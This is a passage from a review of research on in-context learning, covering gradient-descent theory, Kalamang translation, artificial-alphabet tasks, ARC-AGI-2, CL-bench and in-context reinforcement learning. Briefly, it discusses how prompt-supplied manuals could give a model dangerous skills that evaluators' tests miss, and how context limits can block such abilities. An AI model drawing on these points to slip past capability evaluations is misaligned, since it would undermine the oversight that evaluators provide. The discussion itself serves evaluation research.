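```
new w  =  w + 0.1 × (sum over the examples of (y − w·x) · x)
```

If the first guess is w = 0, the sum is 2·1 + 4·2 = 10, so w becomes 1. The next two steps bring it to 1.5 and 1.75, halving the error each time. For a new input of 3, the predictions are 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, approaching the correct answer of 6.

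If a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, a linear model can be fitted to these examples by gradient descent. Starting from a weight of zero with a step size of 0.1, the model's prediction for a new input of 3 after one step is 0.1 × (2·1·3 + 4·2·3), which equals 3. This is a sum of the example answers, 2 and 4, each weighted by 0.1 times the product of its own input and the new one. An attention layer computes the same kind of weighted sum, so one layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, and later layers can carry out more. The match is exact only for a simplified kind of attention without softmax.

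The error halves at every step whatever the hidden number is, so the network does not need to have seen w = 2 in training. The same procedure covers infinitely many tasks, most of them absent from any training set. But it can only fit a single multiplier, so it cannot learn squaring from 1 → 1, 2 → 4 and 3 → 9. The best multiplier for those examples is about 2.6, which gives about 26 for an input of 10, when the right answer is 100.

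The algorithmic and Bayesian accounts are closer than they look. If a learner starts with a bell-shaped prior over every possible w, centred on zero, and expects bell-shaped noise in the answers, Bayes' rule gives exactly ridge regression:

```
w  =  (sum of x·y) / (sum of x² + λ)
```

The constant λ is larger when the prior is narrower or the noise is greater. With λ = 1, the two examples give 10/6 (about 1.67), because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. Ten copies of each example give 100/51 (about 1.96). Selecting a task and learning one are the same calculation here, because the menu contains every number. The important questions are how wide the prior is and whether training produces a wide prior or a short menu.

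### Experiments in which researchers chose the training tasks

Nobody can say exactly which tasks a web-sized corpus contains. Researchers can avoid this problem by training transformers on numerical tasks they generate themselves, which lets them control which tasks are in the training data.

Suppose a transformer trains only on multiplying inputs by 1, 2 or 5, and then receives many examples of multiplying by 3. If it has memorised the three tasks, the best it can do is pick the closest, multiplying by 2, and answer 8 for an input of 4. If it has learned the general method, it will answer 12. Raventós and colleagues (2023) studied this contrast between a predictor suited to the finite set of training tasks and one suited to the whole range they came from. Azizian and Hasan (2026) report in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that, in this study, linear regression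 with 16 or 64 items in the context needed thousands of different training tasks to reach the best performance. They add that the number varies a lot between set-ups.

This helps explain the results on the artificial text with five concepts. If the numbers from regression carry over, five tasks are far too few to move a model from memorising towards a general method.

Azizian and Hasan split the error on a new task into two parts. Task selection is how well the model identifies the task from its context. Generalisation is how well its training on a limited number of tasks carries over to others from the same source. For an ideal predictor, they prove a bound on the selection error of roughly this form:

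```
average distance from the true task  ≤  C · log(1 / π) / T  +  terms of order log(T) / T
```

T is the length of the context, C is a constant, and π is the weight that the pretraining distribution gives to the true task. Because of the logarithm, the context needed grows slowly as the task gets rarer. If one task has a weight of 10⁻² and another 10⁻⁶, the rarer one needs a context about three times as long to make the first term equally small. When the weight is zero, a sharper version of the theorem applies, and the error no longer shrinks to zero. Azizian and Hasan cite several studies that found in-context learning can struggle on tasks outside the training distribution, including a 2023 study by Yadlowsky and colleagues on mixtures of function classes.

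A developer might therefore want a distribution with heavy tails, which gives unusual tasks more weight. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on regression tasks from distributions with the same spread but heavier or lighter tails, and tested them on tasks progressively further from the centre. The models trained with lighter tails did best close to the centre, and those trained with heavier tails did best far from it.

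But the advantage disappeared when there were few training tasks. A model that has seen only a few tasks, some of them extreme, generalises less well to the rest. The problem was worse when the training sequences had long memory, meaning that distant past values affect the next one. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for one type of sequence with long memory, but barely changed it for a type with shorter memory.

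These are small models that predict numbers, and the selection theorem describes an ideal learner. The bound is also hard to apply to a language model because nobody knows π for any given task in a web-sized corpus. The formula explains why rare tasks need longer prompts, but a buyer couldn't use it to work out how many examples a particular task will need.

### What "limited by pretraining" could mean

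The claim that in-context learning is limited by pretraining may mean that a model can do only the tasks that appeared in its pretraining. This reading would make a model's abilities easiest to list, but it has the least support. It describes small models trained on a handful of tasks. It fits poorly with large models that learn a new assignment of symbols to classes for each question, unless pretraining somehow stored every assignment separately.

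A looser claim is that a model can only combine what it learned in pretraining. Xie and colleagues suggest that a concept might split into meaning and form, so that a model could handle pairings absent from its training data through general operations such as copying and reordering. The Stanford AI Lab post applies this to GPT-3's success at an invented task in which sports are labeled as animals and vegetables as sports. On this view, GPT-3 had already learned the categories and how to swap labels, and it used the examples to identify that the task required both.

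Most of the results on labels, including those with arbitrary symbols, fit this claim well. The claim also allows an enormous number of tasks, since ten categories can be matched with ten labels in 3,628,800 ways. If the model were equally good at all of them, a list of what the model can do could cover them with one entry, "sorts items into familiar categories under any labels". The flipped-label experiments show that the model is not equally good at all of them, since it may follow "foo" and "bar" readily and still resist "positive" for a bad review. An accurate entry would need warnings about labels that clash with ordinary usage, and someone would have to test the model to find out which warnings are needed.

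The loosest claim is that pretraining limits a model to certain ways of learning. The regression experiments show that transformers can acquire a method that works on tasks absent from their training data, and that the method has limits. A manual can describe the method instead of every use, as a microprocessor's manual does. For a regression program, the manual would state what kind of relationship the program can find and how its error falls as the amount of data grows.

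A language model would be easy to describe if anyone knew which methods it used. Lu and colleagues found signs of something like a general method in OpenAI's Codex models. They gave the models lists of 16 random numbers, labeled according to a hidden threshold rule. With 32 examples, the largest model reached only 69% accuracy, 19 points better than guessing. The result doesn't show whether the model was fitting a rule or copying labels from similar lists.

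The second and third claims are hard to tell apart on sentiment and news-topic tasks, because models already know so much about those subjects. Separating them takes a task whose rule could not have been in the training text, such as the one Kossen and colleagues made from their private messages. Models did better than guessing on that task. The claims also have different implications for Barnett and Thiergart's worry that a manual in the prompt could supply a dangerous skill that a model lacks. If models only combine what they know, the manual helps when it breaks the skill into steps the model can already do, and evaluators could test those steps separately. If models can learn new rules from the context, those tests would reveal much less.

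## How well models perform tasks absent from their training data

Testing whether a model can learn a new rule from its prompt requires a task that wasn't in its pretraining data. Such tasks are hard to find because developers rarely publish their training text, and even with access to it, a search for exact matches would miss the same task worded differently or in another language. Brown and colleagues had this difficulty with the word puzzles they used to test GPT-3.

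Researchers have several ways to create tasks that are absent from a model's training data, but each leaves something familiar in the task. A program can generate strings in an artificial alphabet that aren't on the web, but the rule that produces them may be in computer science textbooks. A tester can alter a familiar rule, such as the base used for arithmetic, though the model may then fail because the old rule interferes. Private test sets keep the questions off the internet, but questions of the same type are still online. Translating a language with almost no online text involves words and grammar that are new to the model, but its training data includes translations in hundreds of other languages.

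With any of these methods, it helps to ask the same questions without the supplied material. If the model scores near zero without the material and much better with it, the improvement comes from the material. This comparison doesn't show which part of the material matters, as the best-known example of this kind of learning illustrates.

### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The linguist Eline Visser has documented it in a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and a few thousand translated sentences. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues put this material into the prompts of language models and asked for translations. They scored the translations with chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the character sequences in a translation overlap with those in a reference translation. The best model scores were 44.7 into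 English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0.

Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold the whole grammar book, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. The book explains how the language works and illustrates the explanations with translated sentences, so this result alone doesn't show whether the model learned from the explanations, the examples, or both.

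In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's sentence pairs and word pairs, which made up less than a fifth of it, from the rest. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Pro, either part or both, and scored 100 test sentences with chrF++, a version of the measure that also accounts for word order. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

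| What the prompt contained | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request to translate | – | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's sentence and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The same sentences, tidied up, with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The book's explanations without the pairs | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
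| A few similar sentences retrieved for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The sentence pairs alone produced slightly better translations into English than the whole book did, and the tidied sentences came within 0.7 points of the book for translation into Kalamang. The explanations alone raised the score well above what the model achieved with no material, but Aycock and colleagues found that they could predict the scores from the share of the test sentences' vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. So the explanations may have helped mostly through the Kalamang words they mentioned. An 800-token prompt with well-chosen examples beat the whole book for translation into Kalamang.

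A small translation model fine-tuned on the book's sentences scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, practically the same as Gemini with the book. It scored 28.6 translating into English, which was worse than Gemini.

Grammatical information did help in one test, where Gemini received sentences already divided into their smallest meaningful parts and had to label each part with its meaning or grammatical role. It labeled 46.1% of the parts correctly when given the sentence pairs and a compact summary of the language's features, such as its word order. It labeled 40.1% correctly with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. Five systems trained for the task scored between 40.8% and 45.2%.

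Gemini clearly learned something from the material in its prompt, since it could hardly translate Kalamang without it. It mostly learned how particular words and phrases translate, which is more like looking them up than learning a grammar. This is relevant to Barnett and Thiergart's worry about manuals, because many manuals resemble the book's explanations more than its sentence pairs. The evidence is weak, though. The book was written to describe Kalamang to linguists and not to teach people to speak it, the test covers only one kind of skill, and Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model.

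### Artificial alphabets

The Kalamang tests vary the material and hold the number of examples roughly fixed. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) largely does the reverse, varying the number of examples for each task. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, with 1.89 million predictions per model. The items were strings of digits and arbitrary symbols, so that the models would get as little help as possible from their training on ordinary language.

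Eight of the tasks had yes-or-no answers. In the parity task, the model had to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an even number of 0s, and in another, whether a sequence of moves led from the start of a maze to the exit. Prompts contained up to 100 examples, with or without a description of the task, and some asked for a chain of thought.

De Wynter borrowed the standard of success from learning theory. A learner has learned a rule only if its error stays low when new cases come from a different source than the examples. If the parity examples contain mostly 1s, a learner that has grasped parity should do just as well on strings that contain mostly 0s. De Wynter therefore used five test sets for each task, one from the same source as the examples and four progressively further from it, and deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items. A model that had learned the rule would score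 about 95%, and a higher score would suggest memorisation.

| Task | Best average score of the models | Best conventional program |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check that a path visits every point in a network once | 89% | – |
| Check the balance of a vending machine | 81% | 84% |
| Parity | 80% | 95% |
| Connect two pieces of a path through a maze | 77% | – |
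| Check a series of operations on a stack of symbols | 73% | 72% |
| Check a path from the start of a maze to the exit | 63% | – |
| Check that one string is another reversed | 61% | 72% |
| Work out the balance of a vending machine | 16% | – |

Accuracy rose with the number of examples, however de Wynter wrote the prompt, and usually peaked at 50 or 100. With more examples, the differences between the four models shrank and the wording of the instructions mattered less. When de Wynter replaced the task description with random words, scores started very low, but with enough examples they came close to those for prompts with sensible instructions.

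Some of the rise came from the models learning how to format their answers. With two examples and no description, they averaged 9% on the task of connecting two pieces of a path, and with 100 examples they averaged 77%. Random guessing would score 50%. The models scored far below that with two examples because the study counted answers in the wrong format as wrong. Learning the format is closer to task recognition than to learning about mazes.

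Making the test items less like the examples lowered accuracy, usually by a little. Chain-of-thought prompts gave the best result on four tasks, but their accuracy also fell most steeply, at nearly three times the rate for prompts that only described the task. Similar tasks had very different scores. Finding a pattern and checking a path through a maze belong to the same class, based on the simplest machine that can solve them, but their best average scores differ by 31 points.

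De Wynter concludes that in-context learning counts as learning in the mathematical sense but is a weak form of it, because models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt more readily than the relationships that define the task. Models' uneven performance across tasks is good evidence for this. The comparison with conventional programs is less fair than it looks, because those programs could train on 2,000 labelled examples per task, while a prompt held at most 100.

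The study deliberately left out reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before every answer. De Wynter expects them to do better on these tasks but to remain inconsistent and sensitive to changes in the test items. He is probably right that they would do better, since a model can solve parity by writing down a running tally, and one with a programming tool can write a three-line program that always gives the right answer. The scores in the table are therefore probably a poor guide to how well current models perform. Whether reasoning models would remain inconsistent and sensitive is still an open question, but the tests on supplied documents described below give some reason to take that prediction seriously.

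### Altered rules

Older studies test how models perform when a familiar task is given an unfamiliar rule. For example, 46 + 25 is 71 in base 10. In base 9, columns carry at nine instead of ten, so 6 + 5 leaves 2 and carries 1, and the answer is 72. Someone who understands addition can make this adjustment, while someone relying on memorised sums will tend to answer 71.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues built 11 pairs of tasks, each made up of an ordinary task and a version with altered conditions. They tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). The models performed above a trivial level on the altered versions, but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the models' apparent general skill comes from practice with the usual conditions.

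Those results can't be assumed to describe models three years later. The method remains useful, but researchers have always disagreed about how to interpret its results. After psychologists reported that language models could solve analogies between strings of letters, two commentaries criticised their work, both citing tests with a scrambled alphabet. In these tests, the prompt gives a new order for the letters, and the model has to work out what comes next in that order. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the critics had misunderstood some of the original materials, and reported that language models can generalise to the scrambled versions too.

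### ARC-AGI-2 and practice on similar puzzles

Model performance has changed fastest on the private test set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of puzzles on coloured grids that the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. The transformation might be to fill every enclosed area with the colour of its border. Each puzzle has its own transformation, so nobody can prepare by memorising answers.

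In May 2025 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 3.0%. In April 2026 a benchmark newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko listed a score of 85.0%, apparently for GPT-5.5, taken from another company's leaderboard. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, which ARC Prize verified. The 3.0% score therefore did not show a lasting limit on what models can learn from a few examples, and the Kalamang and parity results may not either.

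It is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize publishes training puzzles, and a developer can write a program that generates thousands more in the same style. In December 2024, when ARC Prize tested an early version of o3 on the first ARC-AGI, it reported that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had no score for a version without that training, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it had helped.

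Even after training on the public puzzles, a model that solves the hidden ones is working out new rules from the examples in its prompt. But training on many tasks from one source helps a model with further tasks from that source, as in Azizian and Hasan's regression experiments, and the hidden puzzles come from the same source as the public ones. A high score is therefore strong evidence that a model can solve new grid puzzles and much weaker evidence that it can, say, apply an unfamiliar tax code. Testing a model that had never trained on such puzzles would show how much the training contributed to the score, but developers seldom have a reason to make one.

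### Learning from supplied documents

People who use language models at work are more likely to give them a manual than a grid puzzle. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure how well models learn from material like manuals. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, which average 10,400 tokens each. Experts invented some of the contexts, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. They made others by altering real material, and took the rest from niche or very recent sources. Writing one context and its tasks took about 20 hours.

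Each task has a list of yes-or-no questions, 16.6 on average, and an answer is correct only if it passes all of them. In one task, the context is the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro detected that the function was missing and refused to call it, but its safe alternative left out the required airspace request and the drone's number. The answer passed two of the four questions, so it failed the task.

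GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models tested, solving 23.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1% and GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%, and the average was 17.2%. Without the contexts, the success rate was under 1%. All ten models ran in reasoning mode. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, so insufficient reasoning doesn't seem to be the main problem, at least in these models.

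Epoch AI's *CL-bench* entry describes the benchmark as measuring "learning from context rather than recall of memorized facts". The score of under 1% seems to support that description, but *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 55.4% of the benchmark's checking questions concern local rules about the answer's form or procedure. Only 22.6% concern its content, and the rest were too ambiguous to sort. In the paper's example, a 40,000-token document defines how to log anomalies in a stream of events. If the stream skips a reserved number, the log must contain the exact phrase `Sequence_Gap_Warning`. A model that spots the gap but leaves out the phrase fails.

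No model could guess that phrase without the document, however much it knew about event logs. So a score near zero without the documents shows that the answers depend on them, not that the subject matter was new.

GPT-5.1, at medium effort, passed 76% of the individual questions but solved 22.55% of the tasks, because a task counts as solved only if the model passes every question. If it passed each question independently with a probability of 0.76, it would solve about 1% of tasks with 16.6 questions (0.76^16.6), so its failures must cluster in certain tasks. It missed exactly one question in each of 281 tasks, and would have solved about 37% of all tasks if it had passed those questions too. Three quarters of these single misses concerned local rules.

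Under strict scoring, the judge's errors also matter. GPT-5.1 marked the answers, and in a sample of 100, people agreed with its verdicts more than 90% of the time. If it wrongly failed an answer on just 2% of the grading questions, a perfect answer to a typical task would be marked wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Zhong and colleagues first tried twelve existing methods, many of which help a model find the relevant parts of a long text. None scored more than one point higher than giving GPT-5.1 the whole context. Then they had the model list the document's local rules before answering, check its draft against the list and correct the draft. When they asked for the rules explicitly, the model found 94.4% of those the benchmark tests. *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a related method, which extracts written skills from the context and supplies them with the question.

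| Method | Model | Context alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Context to Skills* | GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 16.5% |
| *From Context to Skills* | GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 25.8% |
| *From Context to Skills* | GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | 14.1% | 19.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1% | 22.3% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 22.6% | 28.1% |

Giving the model a list of rules from a different task lowered its score below the starting point, and asking it for a general criticism of the draft, with the same amount of computation, did not raise the score. The list for the right task therefore helped because of its content. A model that can state a rule when asked, but then breaks it in its answer, has understood more of the document than its score reflects. Under the budgeted definition, its capability depends on whether the budget includes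 three extra calls to the model.

These scores are probably out of date as well, because GPT-5.1 and its rivals date from 2025 and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. Researchers have also started to test models on other kinds of material. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* entry describes a companion set of 405 tasks built on everyday messages and fragmented notes. *CLBench-V* (2026) uses charts, maps and page images. It has separate levels for finding information in the context, applying it, and learning new knowledge from it, which should make it easier to see whether a model failed to find something or failed to learn it.

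### Whether learning from prompts makes a model predictable

Bommasani and colleagues cite in-context learning as a reason to think that nobody can list what a model will do. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Sheng Lu and colleagues instead cite it as a reason for reassurance.

Critics have disputed a claim in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By that definition, nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from small models. Some readers inferred that a larger model might suddenly turn out to reason or plan in ways no one had asked for.

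Sheng Lu and colleagues argue that the tests behind claims of emergent abilities usually include examples in the prompt, which lets the model learn the task from them. When they removed the examples and used models without instruction tuning, they found no emergent abilities that memory and knowledge of language couldn't explain. They suggest that instruction tuning lets a model use instructions in a similar way to examples. If so, a model does what its prompt leads it to do, and developers needn't fear skills that appear on their own. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also connects emergent abilities with in-context learning, and adds that in-context learning doesn't require a sudden jump in performance as models grow.

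Even if the explanation is right, it makes models predictable only if in-context learning is itself predictable, and the evidence on that is mixed. Some patterns hold across models and could be useful to a buyer. On CL-bench, every model examined scored lower as the input got longer, and scores averaged about 6 points lower on tasks that required finding a law in data than on tasks with the rules written out.

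Test scores are a limited guide to how a model will do on a new task or after an update. All the models solved more than 29% of the CL-bench tasks that involve applying written laws and regulations. Scores were lower on legal advice, where a model has to weigh evidence and reach a judgment, and one model's fell by more than 25 points. GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points lower than its predecessor. De Wynter reports a 31-point gap between two formally similar tasks. The survey describes an experiment in which a model lost almost all of its ability to learn from prompts within 2,000 steps of further training on text in a different language, so a measurement of that ability may not hold after the weights are updated.

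The reassuring argument is better supported when the prompt contains nothing relevant. Gemini scored 11.0 on Kalamang without any material, and CL-bench tasks were nearly impossible without their contexts. A developer who controls the context can therefore prevent a model from gaining some abilities. For example, a translation service that accepts one sentence of at most 50 tokens has no room for a grammar book or a manual for something dangerous. This protection covers only skills that require knowledge missing from the weights, and it disappears if the service can search the web or keep notes between attempts.

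## Learning by trial and feedback while in use

A model that can try a task, see how well it did and try again may not need instructions on how to do it. If software adds each attempt and its result to the prompt, the model supplies much of its own context, and the results can give it information that it got from neither its training nor its users. In-context reinforcement learning means improving at a task through trials and rewards recorded in the context, without any change to the weights. It makes it harder to specify what a model can do, because a model that improves this way may no longer perform as it did in testing.

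### A policy that depends on its own history

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and receives rewards, which are numbers that measure its success. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. Reinforcement learning normally improves the policy by changing the weights. In the in-context version the weights stay the same and the history grows:

```
next action  ~  π( task, history )
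history      =  (attempt 1, reward 1), (attempt 2, reward 2), ..., (attempt k, reward k)
```

The function π assigns a probability to each possible action, and "~" means the agent draws an action according to those probabilities. The history is empty before the first attempt. Any later improvement must come from the history, since nothing else in the formula changes.

Researchers first trained networks specifically to learn by trial and feedback while in use. In 2016 Duan and colleagues published RL², which used slow, ordinary reinforcement learning on many tasks to produce a network that could learn a new task quickly. In 2022 Laskin and colleagues introduced Algorithm Distillation, which trained a transformer on records of other programs learning. They also coined the term "in-context reinforcement learning". Their network improved even on new problems where the best choices were the opposite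 of those in training, so it can't just have memorised the answers. Most of this work used small models trained from scratch for games or robotics. Developers had not trained general language models to learn this way, so researchers had to test whether these models could.

### What exploring requires

The simplest test is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. Suppose a player has two buttons and 1,000 presses. Button A pays out a coin 60% of the time and button B 40% of the time. The player doesn't know these rates, and each press gives information only about the button pressed.

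A greedy player presses each button once, then always presses the one with the higher average. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that A pays nothing on its first press and B pays a coin. A's average is then 0, while B's stays above 0 because B has already paid once. The player therefore never presses A again and loses about 200 coins (998 × 0.2). Averaged over all games, the loss from this kind of start is 32 coins, and the player can also get stuck on B in other ways.

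A more patient player presses each button 50 times and then keeps the one that paid more. Pressing B 50 times loses 10 coins compared with pressing A. B pays more in the trial only about 2% of the time, and the player then loses another 180 coins by using it for the remaining 900 presses. That adds about 4 coins to the average loss, for a total of about 14, less than half the greedy player's. But if the game lasted only 100 presses, the trial would take up the whole game.

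Exploring therefore means sometimes pressing the button that looks worse, because its average comes from few presses and many presses remain. To do this from a prompt, a model has to keep an accurate count for each button, treat one or two presses as weak evidence, and account for the length of the game.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the same problem with five buttons, where one gave a reward 60% of the time and the rest 40%. The prompt described the game and listed the results so far. They wrote 32 versions of the prompt by varying five choices, such as whether to hint that exploring is useful and whether to ask for a chain of thought. GPT-4 played 20 games of 500 presses with the plainest version. In more than 60% of them, it pressed the best button only a few times and then never again,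 much like the greedy player. With some other combinations of model and prompt, the model pressed all the buttons about equally often and never settled on the best one.

The only combination that worked was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a chain of thought, and a summary of the number of presses and average payout for each button. Over 40 games of 200 presses, it earned about as much as Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm for these problems. Without the summary, the same prompt failed. Software outside the model produced the summary, so whether GPT-4 had the capability depends on whether that help is allowed.

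These models date from 2023, and most of the GPT-4 tests had only ten games per prompt, so the results are mainly of historical interest. A follow-up, *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), found that models could exploit what they knew in small problems but did worse in moderately large ones. Reasoning models outperformed others of the same size from the same developer but tended to be slow or expensive.

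### Improvement from scores alone

Most work gives a model more to go on than two buttons do. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tried learning by trial on arithmetic puzzles, writing and simulated science experiments. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Put the task in the prompt, with as many earlier attempts and their rewards as the context window allows.
2. Add an instruction either to try something different from every earlier attempt, or to give the best answer possible in light of the highest-scoring ones.
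3. Have the model answer.
4. Score the answer, add it to the record with its score after the word "Reward", and start again.

In the "preset" version the software alternates between the two instructions, and in the "autonomous" version the model decides which to follow. The model gets no written criticism in either.

One task was the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. Given 1, 5, 7 and 12, one solution is (7 − 5) × 12 × 1. GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. It also provided the rewards. After each step, a separate prompt had it rate how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24, from 0 (impossible) to 3 (sure).

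| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt with a short chain of thought | 6% |
| One attempt with a long chain of thought | 47% |
| Reflexion (the model writes reflections on its attempts) | 44% |
| Self-Refine (the model criticises and revises its answer) | 47% |
| Best-of-N (separate attempts, with the best one chosen) | 49% |
| Attempts and rewards, autonomous | 84% |
| Attempts and rewards, preset | 90% |

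These scores count a problem as solved if any of the first fifty attempts was right, so they measure whether the model ever found a correct answer. A user would still have to identify that answer among the attempts, which is trivial in the Game of 24 but may be difficult with a business plan.

A model can improve by using rewards it gave itself, even though they contain no information from outside. Song and colleagues explain this by the common belief that judging an answer is easier than producing one, and they expect such rewards to have a lower ceiling than outside feedback. If they are right, self-scoring mostly brings out abilities that were already in the weights. Outside rewards can also give a model new information.

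ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, gives rewards of the second kind, because a model gets points only when it completes part of an experiment. After enough attempts, GPT-4.1 mini did about 20% better with the record of attempts and rewards than with the rival methods. In another test, models tried to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after their training data ended, and the reward measured overlap with the real abstract. With the record, scores kept rising over 200 rounds, while scores with Best-of-N and Reflexion soon levelled off.

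On creative writing, a language model acting as judge preferred the output of Song and colleagues' method to that of Reflexion 59% of the time and to that of Best-of-N 94% of the time. Song and colleagues also report that the method beat Self-Refine and Reflexion in every setting when they tried other models, but their figures include exceptions. For example, on the AIME mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode solved 80% of problems with their method and 83% with Self-Refine.

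They call their argument a "duck test", meaning that a process that behaves like reinforcement learning in every way probably is reinforcement learning. Performance rose as the record of past attempts grew, and fell when they kept only the last three attempts or set every reward to zero.

### Whether the rewards do the teaching

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, challenged the last of these signs. They kept the attempts in the prompt and changed only the rewards. The four versions had true rewards, flipped rewards (so that the best attempt had the worst score), random rewards, and no rewards. A reinforcement learner given flipped rewards would get worse, because it would pursue whatever had failed.

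The experiments tested Qwen-3.5-9B, a fairly small model, on two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld. When the model could see its earlier attempts and their true rewards, it did clearly better than when it made separate attempts with no record of earlier ones. But it did about as well when the rewards were random or missing, and on the programming problems it did only slightly worse when they were flipped. The model benefited from seeing its earlier attempts, and their scores made little difference.

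Next, they gave six models a fixed set of five attempts for each of 60 programming problems, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, the record with true rewards didn't help. In 133, it helped, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well. True rewards did best in only 14. That last number may understate the effect of rewards, because the group of 133 includes ties, such as when a model solves an easy problem whatever the rewards are.

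Another experiment measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a program matching one of ten past attempts. It did so 16.3% of the time when it saw only the problem, and 34.3% when it also saw the ten programs without rewards. The increase was larger for the worst program (from 0.7% to 3.1%) than for the best (from 1.1% to 1.8%). The model was therefore imitating its past attempts without favoring the good ones. Adding true rewards raised the rate for the best program and lowered it for the worst, but only by about a percentage point. Moving the best program to the end of the list had a bigger effect, raising its rate from 3.0% to 13.2%. An explicit instruction to try a different direction hardly reduced copying.

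The content of the attempts also mattered less than one would expect. On one set of programming problems, records with their lines shuffled worked as well as intact ones, while records from a different problem halved the average score. Kwon and colleagues conclude that useful records must be real attempts at the same task. The evidence from ScienceWorld is weaker, since the model scored about the same with records from another task (−43.0) as with its own history (−42.2).

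This resembles the small effect of random labels that Min and colleagues reported. Kossen and colleagues found a larger effect in a bigger model with longer prompts, and rewards may likewise have a larger effect on bigger models. Kwon and colleagues didn't test models with more than 100 billion parameters, while most of Song and colleagues' main results come from GPT-4.1, whose scores did fall without real rewards. Both groups may be right about the models they tested. Repeating the flipped-reward experiment on larger models, with alternating instructions to explore and exploit, would help settle this.

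Evaluators can better anticipate what a model will learn if it mainly imitates its own attempts. Its prior abilities then limit the improvement, as Kwon and colleagues argue, so sampling many answers before the model receives feedback would show much of what it could later do. Sampling would show much less if the model can follow a reward towards answers that it would almost never give at first.

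### Training models to learn across attempts

Developers can also train for the ability deliberately. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ORBIT, tested on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. During training, a model played the same instance of a game three times in a row, with all its earlier moves in the context. The reward was the number of successes across the three attempts, so a model could lose the first attempt and still score well if what it learned helped it win the other two.

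They measure learning by regret, which is the gap between a player's results and the best possible ones:

```
regret  =  T × (best possible result per attempt)  −  (expected total over T attempts)
```

If the best player always wins and a model's chances of winning over three attempts are 20%, 40% and 60%, its regret is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. A model that stays at 20% has a regret of 2.4.

The training games were rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The test games were a maze where the player sees only the surrounding squares, and Mastermind, where the player guesses a hidden sequence from hints. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's success rates on the third attempt.

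| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games made the model better at mazes but worse at Mastermind. ORBIT also improved from one attempt to the next in both games. In one maze, the model noted that going up had failed before and went right instead, though nobody had told it to reflect on its failures.

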